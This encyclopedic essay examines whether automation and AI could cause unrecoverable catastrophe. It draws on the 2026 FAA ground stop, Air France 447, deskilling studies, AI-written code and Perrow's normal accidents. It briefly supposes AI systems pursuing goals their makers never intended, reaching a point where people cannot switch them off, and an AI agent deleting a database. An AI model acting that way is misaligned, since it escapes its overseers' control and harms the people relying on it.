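# Complex-system failure and black-swan risk in widely deployed automated systems

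## The argument from automation to catastrophe

A complex-system failure is a breakdown caused by interactions among a system's parts that its designers and operators did not expect. Researchers have studied such failures in nuclear plants, power grids, financial markets and computer networks, and some now study them in artificial intelligence (AI). Black-swan risk, named after the essayist Nassim Taleb's term for extreme events outside prior expectation, is the risk that the worst future breakdown will be unlike any on record. Together, the two ideas form an argument that ordinary automation could lead to a global and perhaps permanent catastrophe.

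People who discuss the argument often conflate three claims: that large failures will happen, that they could be global, and that one could be impossible to recover from. The evidence for the first is much better than for the third. A recent accident in American aviation shows how large the difference is.

### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

On a Friday afternoon in November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted commercial departures nationwide for more than four hours. The trouble began at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where L3Harris, the contractor that operates the FAA's telecommunications network, was replacing an ageing copper line with optical fibre. The change required a new router, a Juniper model from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, to translate between older parts of the network and newer digital equipment. L3Harris had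 installed such devices at least 68 times before without problems, according to WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*.

Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, described the sequence to Congress on 1 December, as FedScoop reported in *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. A technician tried to install the router on 21 October, could not get it to work and suspended the job. The technician tried again on 13 November and had trouble again. A fault in the main fibre line, which the technician did not know about, kept the router from configuring itself properly. The technician forced the configuration through. Messages then flooded a backup copper line and spread across the network.

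The flood consisted of 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to FAA figures reported by MeriTalk. A second router in Amarillo, Texas, where L3Harris had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier, also malfunctioned. The load destabilised the network's older equipment and the radar feeds and radio links that passed through it. The instability spread to 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, and then to several facilities that handle airport approaches.

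Controllers noticed the inconsistent data at 3:36 p.m. Eastern time, and the FAA ordered the stop at 3:54 and lifted it at 8:15, according to the timeline in IBTimes UK's *What Caused the US FAA Ground Stop*. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air, and all landed safely. Operators cancelled some 12,462 flights that day, though not all of them because of the stop. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working throughout. The network steadied after L3Harris blocked the El Dorado and Amarillo sites. The FAA switched off the broadcasting function on the routers that had started the flood and, as a precaution, on about 60 similar ones.

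On 30 November, L3Harris announced its finding that two types of router were incompatible and said the recent switch to fibre had compounded the problem. The FAA has confirmed only part of this. In testimony the next day, Bedford drew on a preliminary analysis by the agency and agreed with L3Harris about the flood and the work that set it off, but he blamed a bad installation and an improper configuration. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy went further on 2 December. He said the router was sound, called the accident "our vendor's error", and asked the department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris, as MeriTalk reported in *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*.

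Cisco, which made the older routers, has given much the same account as Duffy. In a postmortem described in The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, Cisco wrote that the two types can work together if properly integrated. It added that L3Harris had enabled a broadcasting feature on routers at the edge of the network, although the feature belongs nearer the centre. Hewlett Packard Enterprise says its device did what the installer configured it to do. All of these parties have an interest in who is blamed, including the FAA, whose department is asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control. The order of events seems fairly well established, but it is still unclear who was at fault.

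### The five premises

Accidents like this one are the raw material of the larger argument, which has five premises:

1. Automation makes the world more complex and more tightly coupled. Tight coupling is a lack of slack, so that a change in one part reaches others before anyone can step in.
2. Complex, tightly coupled systems have failures that nobody can entirely foresee or design out.
3. Failures can spread from part to part, or strike many places at once, and wide deployment of the same AI makes this worse.
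4. The sizes of such failures have a heavy tail, meaning that very large events are far more likely than a bell curve would suggest. The past record therefore understates the worst case.
5. A large enough failure could be beyond recovery.

The conclusion is that deploying AI at scale carries some risk of accidentally causing a permanent catastrophe, and that a good safety record so far does not rule one out. The premises do not determine how large the risk is.

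The argument combines ideas from different fields. In the 1980s sociologists began to treat accidents as products of how a system is organised. The most prominent was Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems accidents are unavoidable. Around 2000 Duncan Watts, Albert-László Barabási and other network scientists worked out how the pattern of links in a network affects what happens when it loses a part. Taleb brought heavy tails to a wide readership in *The Black Swan* (2007), writing mostly about finance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had by then set out the idea of existential risk, and writers on AI have since joined it to the older material. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside count accidents inside organisations among four sources of danger. Perrow was mainly explaining plants, ships and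 aircraft, and the network scientists were explaining systems like power grids and the internet. The concern with permanent loss came from the separate work on existential risk, so evidence for the earlier premises does not automatically support it.

A simple decomposition makes the point clearer. Any failure beyond recovery is also large and global, so for a given period, such as the next hundred years:

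P(unrecoverable failure) = P(large failure) × P(global, given large) × P(unrecoverable, given global)

Suppose that a large failure is certain, and that the chance of at least one global failure is one in ten. If the third factor is also one in ten, the risk over the period is one in a hundred. If the third factor is one in 100,000, the risk is one in a million. These numbers are invented, but the spread between them fairly illustrates how hard the risk is to estimate. Accident records can help to estimate the first factor and perhaps the second. They contain no case of the third, so two people who agree about every accident in history could still make estimates of the risk that differ by a factor of 10,000.

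### Complex systems, accidents and catastrophes

A system is complex when its behaviour depends on interactions among its parts that nobody can work out by studying each part separately. A mechanical watch has many parts but is not complex in this sense, because a watchmaker who understands each wheel and spring can work out what the whole will do. The FAA's network is complex. The flood came from the combination of a new router that followed its settings, if its maker is right, older routers that had been in service for years, and a backup line that the site had in case the main one gave trouble.

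The boundary between complicated and complex systems is blurry, partly because it shifts with what people know. Once engineers have traced a path like the one from El Dorado, they can put it on a checklist, and that part of the network becomes merely complicated. Calling a system complex is therefore partly a judgement about how many such paths remain untraced, which is hard to measure because nobody has found them yet.

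A failure occurs when a part or a whole system stops doing what people rely on it to do. An accident is an unintended event in which one or more failures harm people, property or a service that people need. The unstable routers were failures. The lost afternoon of flying was an accident, but a mild one, because the FAA accepted thousands of cancellations to avoid the risk of something worse. This definition excludes sabotage and war. AI systems raise a borderline case, since a system might cause unintended harm by working smoothly towards a goal its makers never meant to give it, without anything breaking in the way a router breaks.

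A global catastrophe is serious harm on a world scale from which recovery remains possible. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, which includes permanent loss of control over its own future. Many writers use "global catastrophic risk" loosely enough to cover both, which is one way claims about the two get confused. The difference is permanence, so a death toll alone does not determine which kind of catastrophe an event is. A war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. If people handed control of their affairs to machines and could never take it back, that could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

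### How far the ground stop supports the argument

The El Dorado work offers some support for the first premise, that automation adds complexity and removes slack. The equipment that caused trouble was there because old and new systems had to run side by side. Qazinform's article *When one gear slips*, which connects the outage to Perrow's idea of tight coupling, identifies this transition period as the time of greatest vulnerability. Speed also mattered, since only 18 minutes passed between the first sign of trouble and a decision to stop the country's departures.

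But a single accident cannot establish a trend, and this one had a close precedent. IBTimes UK's *FAA Ground Stop*, citing the inspector general's findings, reports that in 2009 a technician from L3Harris's predecessor misconfigured a router during a move to fibre and disrupted 129 air traffic facilities. Two similar accidents 17 years apart suggest that the network has long been fragile, but they do not show that it is getting worse.

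The precedent also complicates the second premise, that some failures will always escape foresight. Bedford told Congress he was surprised that work at such a remote site could have such an effect, and he spoke of "a dormant vulnerability" in the network's design. But there had been warnings. The first installation attempt had failed, and the FAA's report on the 2009 outage had found that a system for alerting engineers to overloaded routers did not work. In 2026, according to Cisco, L3Harris was again slow to detect the instability. It seems that people could have foreseen this kind of failure, but that hardly anyone would have predicted the specific way it happened.

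Senator Maria Cantwell asked Duffy why an installation should bring down the network after 68 had gone well. Part of the answer may be that a small risk in each installation adds up over many. Suppose that each installation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of setting off a flood. A run of 68 clean installations would then be 93 per cent likely (0.999 to the power of 68), so it would be very weak evidence of safety. The FAA's changeover should eventually involve more than 3,600 routers, and over that many, the chance of at least one flood would be about 97 per cent. The one-in-a-thousand figure is made up, and real installations are neither identical nor independent. Still, the core of the case that large failures will happen is that an excellent record early in deployment is compatible with near-certain trouble by the end.

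One could reply that people learn from failures, but the second premise concerns failure paths that nobody has found yet. The FAA and L3Harris responded by disabling a function and planning closer monitoring, and Duffy assured the Senate that this particular incident would not happen again. That may well be right, but it shows only that engineers can repair what they have already seen.

The evidence is strongest on the first half of the third premise, that failures spread. Work at one rural site disturbed most of the country's high-altitude control centres. The trouble affected controllers' primary and backup lines alike, so the backups gave less protection than their number would suggest. The second half of the premise, about AI, gets nothing from this case. Jalopnik noted in *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country* that AI does not appear to have played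 a part. Nor did the failure go global. Canada's air traffic systems ran normally, even as Air Canada cancelled its remaining flights to the United States for the evening. Disruption crossed the border while the fault itself stayed inside the network that carried it. A worldwide failure of this type would need a worldwide network, or the same flaw in many separate ones. (Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase had outages within days of the ground stop, but from unrelated causes.)

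A single event provides no evidence on the fourth premise, which concerns the sizes of many events. On the fifth, the ground stop is, if anything, an example of successful recovery. Departures resumed the same evening, and airline schedules took a few days to settle. Aviation has a safe state because aircraft can land and stay on the ground, and enough radio and radar kept working to get them there. An FAA employee helped trace the fault to El Dorado, which allowed L3Harris to block the site. The airports, aircraft, crews and the rest of the economy were intact.

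An unrecoverable failure would have to disable all of these protections everywhere and keep them disabled. A larger ground stop would not come much closer to doing that. A month without flights would be an economic disaster, but people would still have the knowledge, tools and authority to restart the network afterward.

No record could contain a case of human extinction, because nobody would be left to keep it, so the lack of a precedent is weak evidence against the fifth premise. But this gives no reason to believe the premise. Such a reason would have to come from studying what survivors of a global collapse would need to rebuild, or whether AI systems could reach a point where people could no longer switch them off, rather than from past cases.

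## Does automation make the world more complex?

The first premise is partly that automation adds parts and connections to the world's systems and removes slack from them. It also concerns people, because a plant becomes more complex when its operators come to understand less of it, even if the equipment has not changed. The best-known argument about automation, now more than forty years old, is about this human side.

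### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process can make its human operators both more important and less able to do their job. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

She argues that a designer who thinks of operators as slow and unreliable will automate every task that a machine can do. The operators are left with an arbitrary collection of hard tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. They have to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong.

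Operators who take over from an automated system need skills that the automation has kept them from practising. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching a screen may have become a novice again. Knowledge fades too, since people best remember what they use often. Operators also usually take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than a normal day does. Having to step in at once makes this harder, because they have no time to get a feel for what the process is doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do that.

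Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Laboratory studies found that even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where little happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. A more basic problem is that people cannot check a computer's decisions as they happen, because firms install computers to decide faster than people and take more into account. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

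Her last irony is that people need more training as automation improves, because they step in less often. She suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or at least use simulators, though nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. If a failure was too fast for people and engineers could not provide a reliable automatic response, she thought they should not build the plant unless the consequences of failure were acceptable.

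The paper is five pages long and consists mostly of reasoning, supported by small studies of the time. It gives no estimate of how often lost skill leads to an accident. The people supervising automated plants in 1983 had often run them by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have that experience.

### Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, was cruising over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals apparently blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected. Four minutes and 23 seconds later the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's civil aviation accident investigation agency, the BEA, describes the sequence.

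The original fault was small. The left-hand display showed the wrong speed for 29 seconds, and the right-hand one did so for about a minute at most. The pilots were expected to keep the aircraft's pitch and thrust at safe values and then work through a procedure for unreliable airspeed. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain, who had been resting, came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and he did not recognise the stall either.

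Much of this fits Bainbridge's argument. In the previous six months the co-pilot at the controls had logged 368 flying hours but only 16 landings and 18 take-offs. Neither co-pilot had trained in manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming. They seem never to have acquired the skill they needed, which is what Bainbridge feared for later generations. The captain had to diagnose an emergency he had not seen develop.

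The automation also confused the crew directly. The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but the cockpit displays did not show this clearly. The stall warning was misleading too. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the computers treated the readings of the wings' angle as invalid, and the warning stopped. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he reacted by pulling the nose back up, and the warning stopped. It is reasonable for a computer to reject doubtful readings and for a pilot to treat a warning as bad news, but the combination discouraged the correct action.

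The crash does not show how often such accidents happen. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise without straying far from their flight path, which is partly why the airline, the manufacturer and the regulators thought they had the risk under control. The pilots' lack of practice was also only one of several causes. An Associated Press investigation found that Airbus had known of problems with this type of probe since at least 2002, according to the agency's *Brazilian Grieving Father Still Seeks Justice After Airbus, Air France Guilty Verdict*. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter, reversing a 2023 acquittal. The presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes behind the pilots' actions, according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*. Both companies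 said they would appeal.

### Automation bias and deskilling

Researchers now divide the human problem into automation bias and deskilling. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it, which does harm when the running machine is wrong. Deskilling is the loss of unaided ability through reliance on a machine, so the harm comes once the machine is off. Some of the clearest recent measurements of both come from medicine.

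*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. On those cases, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced readers and from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced ones. The experimenters used far more errors than a working system would make, and no patient depended on the answers, so the results are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a clinic. Some of the effect may also be unrelated to machines, since in another experiment in the review, wrong advice misled physicians to a similar extent when they thought it came from a human expert.

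The most discussed evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and switched it on for some days and off for others. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

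This before-and-after comparison had no control group. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned that factors other than AI might have influenced the result. The number of advanced adenomas doctors found per examination hardly changed.

A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no deskilling. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI and in 27.2 per cent after they stopped. The odds of finding one fell by an estimated 7 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 24 per cent to a rise of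 12 per cent), compared with a fall of 31 per cent (11 to 47 per cent) in the Polish study. The two studies counted different growths and used different tools, but the intervals overlap, so a modest loss of skill is compatible with both. A loss as large as the Polish estimate now looks less likely.

Even if the Polish figure is right, patients might be better off with AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points while it was on. If familiarity with AI lowers the rate by 6 points whenever it is off, a hospital's average detection rate rises as long as it uses AI in more than about 43 per cent of examinations. For catastrophic risk, though, the timing of the losses matters more than the average. Deskilling lowers detection only when the AI is unavailable, and a failure at one supplier could make it unavailable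 in many hospitals on the same day.

### Four ways to add complexity

Automation adds parts to the systems themselves, including safeguards that can fail or misfire like any other part. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 12 November 2026 because of three simultaneous conditions, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026): a dormant defect in how Windows handled processors and memory, a shortage of gateway servers because some were offline, and a surge of traffic from a failover (an automatic switch to spare equipment) in Teams, Microsoft's messaging service. Failovers are meant to keep a service running, but this one added load to a system that was already short of capacity.

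Automation also connects systems that used to be separate. On 20 October 2026, a power problem at a Google data centre in London affected 38 cloud services. Revolut and Lloyds customers had trouble with their banking apps, and courts had trouble with video links. Banks and courts have little reason to plan for each other's breakdowns, and they didn't need to before they rented computing from the same provider.

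A third source of complexity is the pace of change. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that engineers and AI agents had completed a difficult code migration six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier, according to Jacobs's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Speed is a problem when faults take a while to show. At Microsoft, a bug from July disabled more than 80 per cent of the gateway servers in November, according to PYMNTS's *Chase, Microsoft and FAA Meltdowns Hand AI Its Big Moment*. If a team changes its system once a week, a fault that stays hidden for four months will be followed by about 17 other changes before it appears. At six times the pace, it will be followed by about 100, any of which might have triggered it.

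Finally, automation can fill a system with code and decisions that no person has examined. Sánchez describes a commercial model that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Doctors had not noticed, because they saw its alerts one patient at a time.

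The figures for AI-written code are striking but hard to compare. AI generated about a quarter of Google's new code in October 2024, half by late 2025 and 75 per cent by April 2026. In *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI*, Thubron reports that Anthropic's finance chief has put the company's share at more than 90 per cent, and lists 65 per cent at Snap and about 35 per cent at Fubo. Thubron notes that some companies count new code, others count shipped code, and others include code that AI only helped to write. Most also have a reason to advertise a high number.

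Broader measurements give lower shares, partly because they are older. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) applied a trained classifier to public projects and estimated that AI wrote 30 per cent of Python functions by American programmers in December 2024. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) examined 1,000 leading projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and attributed to AI about 45 per cent of files in TypeScript, a language common in web applications, but only 27 per cent in C, which programmers use for much low-level software. If that difference has lasted, AI-written code is less common in the low-level software that other programs run on than in the applications themselves. Respondents to a survey of 1,149 professionals by the software company Sonar estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 per cent of their code in 2025. Nobody has yet measured the share for the whole industry,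 as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) points out.

These figures don't show how much code has gone unread. Google says its engineers review and approve the code AI produces. But if an engineer's tools write five times as much code and the engineer spends the same hours reading, each line gets only a fifth of the attention. The engineer is then in much the same position as Bainbridge's operator, checking work that was given to a machine because the machine is faster. Reviewers can use AI to help them read, which may catch many errors but leave people understanding even less of the whole system.

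A related claim about security is that AI now finds software flaws so fast that companies have to rush out patches, and that rushed patches cause outages. This is plausible because once a flaw is public, defenders need to patch it before attackers exploit it, and they may feel they lack time for testing. A bad update can do wide damage, as one from the security firm CrowdStrike did in July 2024, though AI finding flaws did not prompt that update.

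The outages of November 2026 provide little support for the claim. Microsoft blamed a bug and changes to its network, JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and the FAA's outage began with a router replacement. Apple, which had an outage the same week, mentioned only an internal update, which could have been a security patch. The same AI tools can also test patches before release and reduce the number of hidden faults by finding and fixing flaws. It is unclear whether the net effect is more outages or fewer. Finding out would require comparing how often emergency patches and ordinary updates fail, and checking whether emergency patches have become more common.

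### The case that automation simplifies

There is a good case that automation often reduces complexity. When a program sends a worker's hours straight to the payroll system, nobody has to copy them by hand, which removes a step and the typing errors people made in it. Automation also puts machinery behind stable interfaces, which are fixed, simple ways to use a system without knowing how it works inside. For example, a phone app that requests a balance from a bank depends only on the form of the request and the reply, so the bank can replace everything behind them without breaking the app. Counting parts is a poor way to measure complexity because, if engineers keep the interfaces few and stable, a system can gain millions of parts while the number of interactions anyone has to worry about stays small.

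AI can extend this work. Google uses it to restructure old code as well as write new code, and engineers can use it in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification.

Automation can reduce work and improve results. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of almost 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard system of two readings. Their reading workload fell by 44 per cent, and cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common.

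Aviation is the strongest example. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of death on a commercial flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Cockpits became far more automated over the same decades. Arguing from famous accidents such as Air France 447 makes automation look worse than it is, because the crashes that autopilots and automatic warnings prevented left no accident reports.

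This case shows that automation can make a system simpler for the people who use it, and in ordinary operation it often does. But automation alone does not explain the aviation record. Engines, weather forecasting and accident investigation also improved, and airlines pay for regular simulator training, one of the remedies Bainbridge recommended. After Air France 447, regulators changed the rules for airspeed sensors, and airlines changed how they train pilots. An industry that automates without similar spending may not get the same results.

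Interfaces, too, simplify only while they hold. When one fails, the people who relied on it face machinery that they never had to understand. Bainbridge saw a version of this in process plants, where automatic controls can keep compensating for a growing fault, so that the operator sees nothing unusual until it is too late to regain control. A narrower version of the premise therefore survives: automation tends to replace frequent small errors with rarer failures that fewer people know how to handle. (David Manheim has raised a similar worry about civilisation as a whole.)

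### Are large outages becoming more frequent?

NDTV Profit counted four big technology failures in the week of the ground stop, between 12 and 17 November 2026. They were at Microsoft, the FAA, JPMorgan Chase and Apple.

Microsoft's outage reached furthest. It lasted about a day or more and affected users in 74 countries, including at hospitals, universities and government offices. Accounts of the cause vary. NDTV Profit describes a problem from an earlier capacity upgrade that surfaced after a recent network change, while PYMNTS emphasises the bug from July and CityNews the combination of three conditions. All three could be describing parts of the same sequence of events.

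The failure at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November was simpler and more contained. A bug in a system on the bank's own premises slowed online banking, transfers and payments over Zelle, an American payment network. Customers of other banks had trouble only when they dealt with Chase. Complaints about rival banks also rose on Downdetector, a website that collects users' reports of outages. Some of those complaints were probably about payments to or from Chase, so anyone counting outages carelessly could have mistaken one failure for several.

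The companies' explanations are similar in that most involve hidden bugs or routine changes and none involves an attack. But PYMNTS calls the incidents it covers, which do not include Apple's, unrelated, and CityNews suggests that their timing may be a coincidence. Unrelated events can cluster by chance. If failures of this size happen at random, the chance that some six-day stretch in a given year will contain four of them is about 1 per cent at an average rate of one failure a month, and about 44 per cent at three a month.

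Whether the cluster is remarkable depends on how common such failures are, which depends on what counts as one. The four in November were very unequal. Apple's disruption would probably have attracted much less notice in a quiet month, and people who list incidents after noticing a pattern tend to include whatever fits it. Even if the failures in one bad week did share a cause, that would not establish a trend over years.

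Vendors' counts of AI-related incidents have similar weaknesses. According to TechRadar's *How to build enterprise resilience in the face of growing AI risk*, the software company StackGen examined nearly 178,000 public incidents and found that AI-related ones now make up more than a tenth of reported outages, about six times the rate in 2023. The article was written by an executive at Fusion Risk Management, which sells software for dealing with such risks. The figure may still be right, but "AI-related" can cover anything from an AI agent deleting a database to a chatbot going offline. There were also far fewer AI services in 2023. If they now make up a tenth of all services that report outages, they would account for about a tenth of the outages even if they were as reliable as other services.

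The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres and advises their operators, asks operators each year whether they have had an outage in the previous three years. The share reporting one fell fairly steadily from 78 per cent in 2020 to 53 per cent in 2024. This is evidence against the idea that everything is breaking more often. But the surveys concern data centres, and a cloud service can fail while every building that houses it has power and cooling. Uptime also reported that IT and networking problems were causing a growing share of serious outages, which it linked to greater complexity.

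A count of outages also gives a power cut at a small company's data centre the same weight as a failure that disrupts offices in 74 countries. If more organisations move from their own machines to a few large providers, the number of outages could keep falling while the largest ones grow.

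## Normal accidents

Automation may leave behind rarer failures that fewer people know how to handle. Charles Perrow thought that in some systems, better design could not remove these failures. He developed this view while studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and extended it to other technologies in *Normal Accidents*.

Perrow distinguishes two kinds of accident. In a component-failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow in a sequence the designers anticipated. A truck crash caused by brake failure on a hill is a component-failure accident, however many people die. In a normal accident, which Perrow also calls a system accident, several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated, and for some critical period the operators cannot understand what is happening.

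Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, though they may be rare. Piccard (2011), in *Book Review*, gives Perrow's rough figures for American nuclear power. Plants filed about 3,000 reports a year of events that might affect safety. Perrow thought about 300 of these were serious enough to count as accidents, and that 5 to 10 per cent of those accidents, or 15 to 30 a year, were normal ones. Accidents in the industry had injured very few people.

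### Interaction and coupling

Two properties make a system prone to normal accidents. One is interactive complexity. Interactions are linear when parts affect one another in an expected order, or at least in plain view. If one station on an assembly line stops, the stations after it run out of work, and everyone can see why. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another outside the planned sequence and out of sight. A chemical plant may save fuel by using waste heat from one stage to warm another. A fault in the heat exchanger then disturbs both stages at once, and the operators have to tell two sets of symptoms apart. Perrow thought most interactions in any system are linear; a dangerous system might have 90 per cent linear interactions where a safer one has 99.

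The other property is tight coupling. In a tightly coupled system, processes cannot wait, the steps have to happen in one order, and only one method will reach the goal. The only spares and buffers are those the designers built in. In a loosely coupled system, people can improvise. For example, a university that loses a lecturer can find a replacement, postpone the course or let students take a different one.

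The two properties are independent, so Perrow drew them as the axes of a chart. The table gives examples from each quadrant, with the type of organisation he thought each needs.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, railways: central control | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft: central control and local discretion at once |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing, post offices: either will work | Universities, research firms: local discretion |

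A dam can kill thousands of people when it fails, but Perrow doesn't count this as a normal accident, because the failure is easy to understand. Systems can also move around the chart. In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001), Perrow writes that air traffic became less tightly coupled once rules kept aircraft further apart and on narrow routes. (The telecommunications network behind the 2026 ground stop seems to have been more tightly coupled than the traffic it served.)

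### Three Mile Island

The reactor that failed at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, had two loops of water. The primary loop carried heat away from the core under high pressure. Water in the secondary loop absorbed that heat and turned to steam, which drove the turbine. On 28 March 1979, according to Piccard's summary of Perrow's account, four things went wrong within 13 seconds.

The pumps in the secondary loop stopped. Perhaps a cupful of water had leaked from a seal in the equipment that purified the loop, and this probably set off a false signal. The turbine then shut down, and the secondary loop stopped drawing heat from the primary one.

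Emergency pumps started up to replace the lost flow. The operators confirmed that the pumps were running, but the pumps were working against closed valves. Maintenance workers had shut the valves two days earlier and left them shut. Two indicator lights might have alerted the operators, but a repair tag covered one of them. Eight minutes passed before anyone found the problem.

Pressure in the primary loop rose, and the reactor shut down automatically. The core still needed cooling, because nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat for days after the chain reaction stops. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, which let radioactive coolant drain out of the loop.

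The last of the four failures hid the stuck valve from the operators. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve had closed, but the light responded only to the electrical signal to close it. The plant had installed this light after an earlier failure of the same valve. The operators could not rely on readings from the drain pipe, which might have revealed the leak, because the valve had already been leaking slightly for weeks.

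The operators then followed their training, which made the accident worse. High-pressure pumps had begun to inject cold water into the primary loop. No gauge showed how much water covered the core, so the operators judged it from the pressuriser, a surge tank attached to the loop. The level there was rising, which suggested too much water, but coolant was escaping and steam was forming in the core. They had been trained not to let the pressuriser fill up, because a full tank could not cushion the pipes against shocks, so they cut back the injection. The relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes and released 32,000 gallons, about a third of the coolant.

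The operators had other evidence that something was badly wrong, but it was hard to use. According to Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), so many alarms sounded that the operators had to turn some off. At one point the computer's printout was an hour and a half behind. When the instruments showed a sudden spike in pressure, the operators put it down to a faulty instrument, which was reasonable because other instruments were faulty. About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived worked out what was happening. More than half of the core melted. Hydrogen from the overheated fuel rods exploded inside the containment building, and the pressure reached about half of what the building was designed to withstand.

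The presidential commission put most of the blame on the operators. Consultants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission blamed the equipment, displays, procedures and training. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow as writing, "The system caused the accident, not the operators."

Perrow also called the accident unforeseeable, which is harder to accept. Eighteen months earlier, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the injection. They avoided damage partly because the plant was running at only 9 per cent of capacity. Engineers at Babcock and Wilcox, which built both reactors, wrote a memo urging the company to warn its customers, but the memo stalled in the customer service department. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at another utility, had independently written a description of almost the whole sequence.

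Perrow answers that such warnings stand out only afterwards. The regulator received about 2,000 event reports a year and had no good way to analyse them. The memo's advice was also less obviously right than it looks. After the accident, Babcock and Wilcox told plants to keep the injection running, but this proved dangerous when another plant did so a few months later, and the instructions were changed back to something closer to the old ones. This is a strong reply on the question of blame. But people in the industry had foreseen the sequence, and the operators had not received a warning that already existed. An organisation can improve how it passes on warnings even if it can't foresee everything, so Three Mile Island is a less clear example of a normal accident than Perrow made it out to be.

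### The argument for inevitability

Perrow's case that some systems are bound to have normal accidents has five steps:

1. Every part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings.
2. In a complex system, some small failures will combine in ways that nobody has anticipated.
3. In a tightly coupled system, the effects will spread before anyone can work out what is happening.
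4. Complex interactions call for people on the spot who have the discretion to deal with surprises. Tight coupling calls for central control and fixed procedures.
5. No organisation can fully supply both.

The first step is hard to deny, and the second is partly arithmetic. Three Mile Island had between one and two thousand valves. A thousand valves make about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three, and valves are only one type of part. Almost all of these combinations are harmless, but engineers cannot check them all to find the few that are not. Perrow points out that operators trained for failures with a single main cause because the number of accidents with several causes was nearly limitless.

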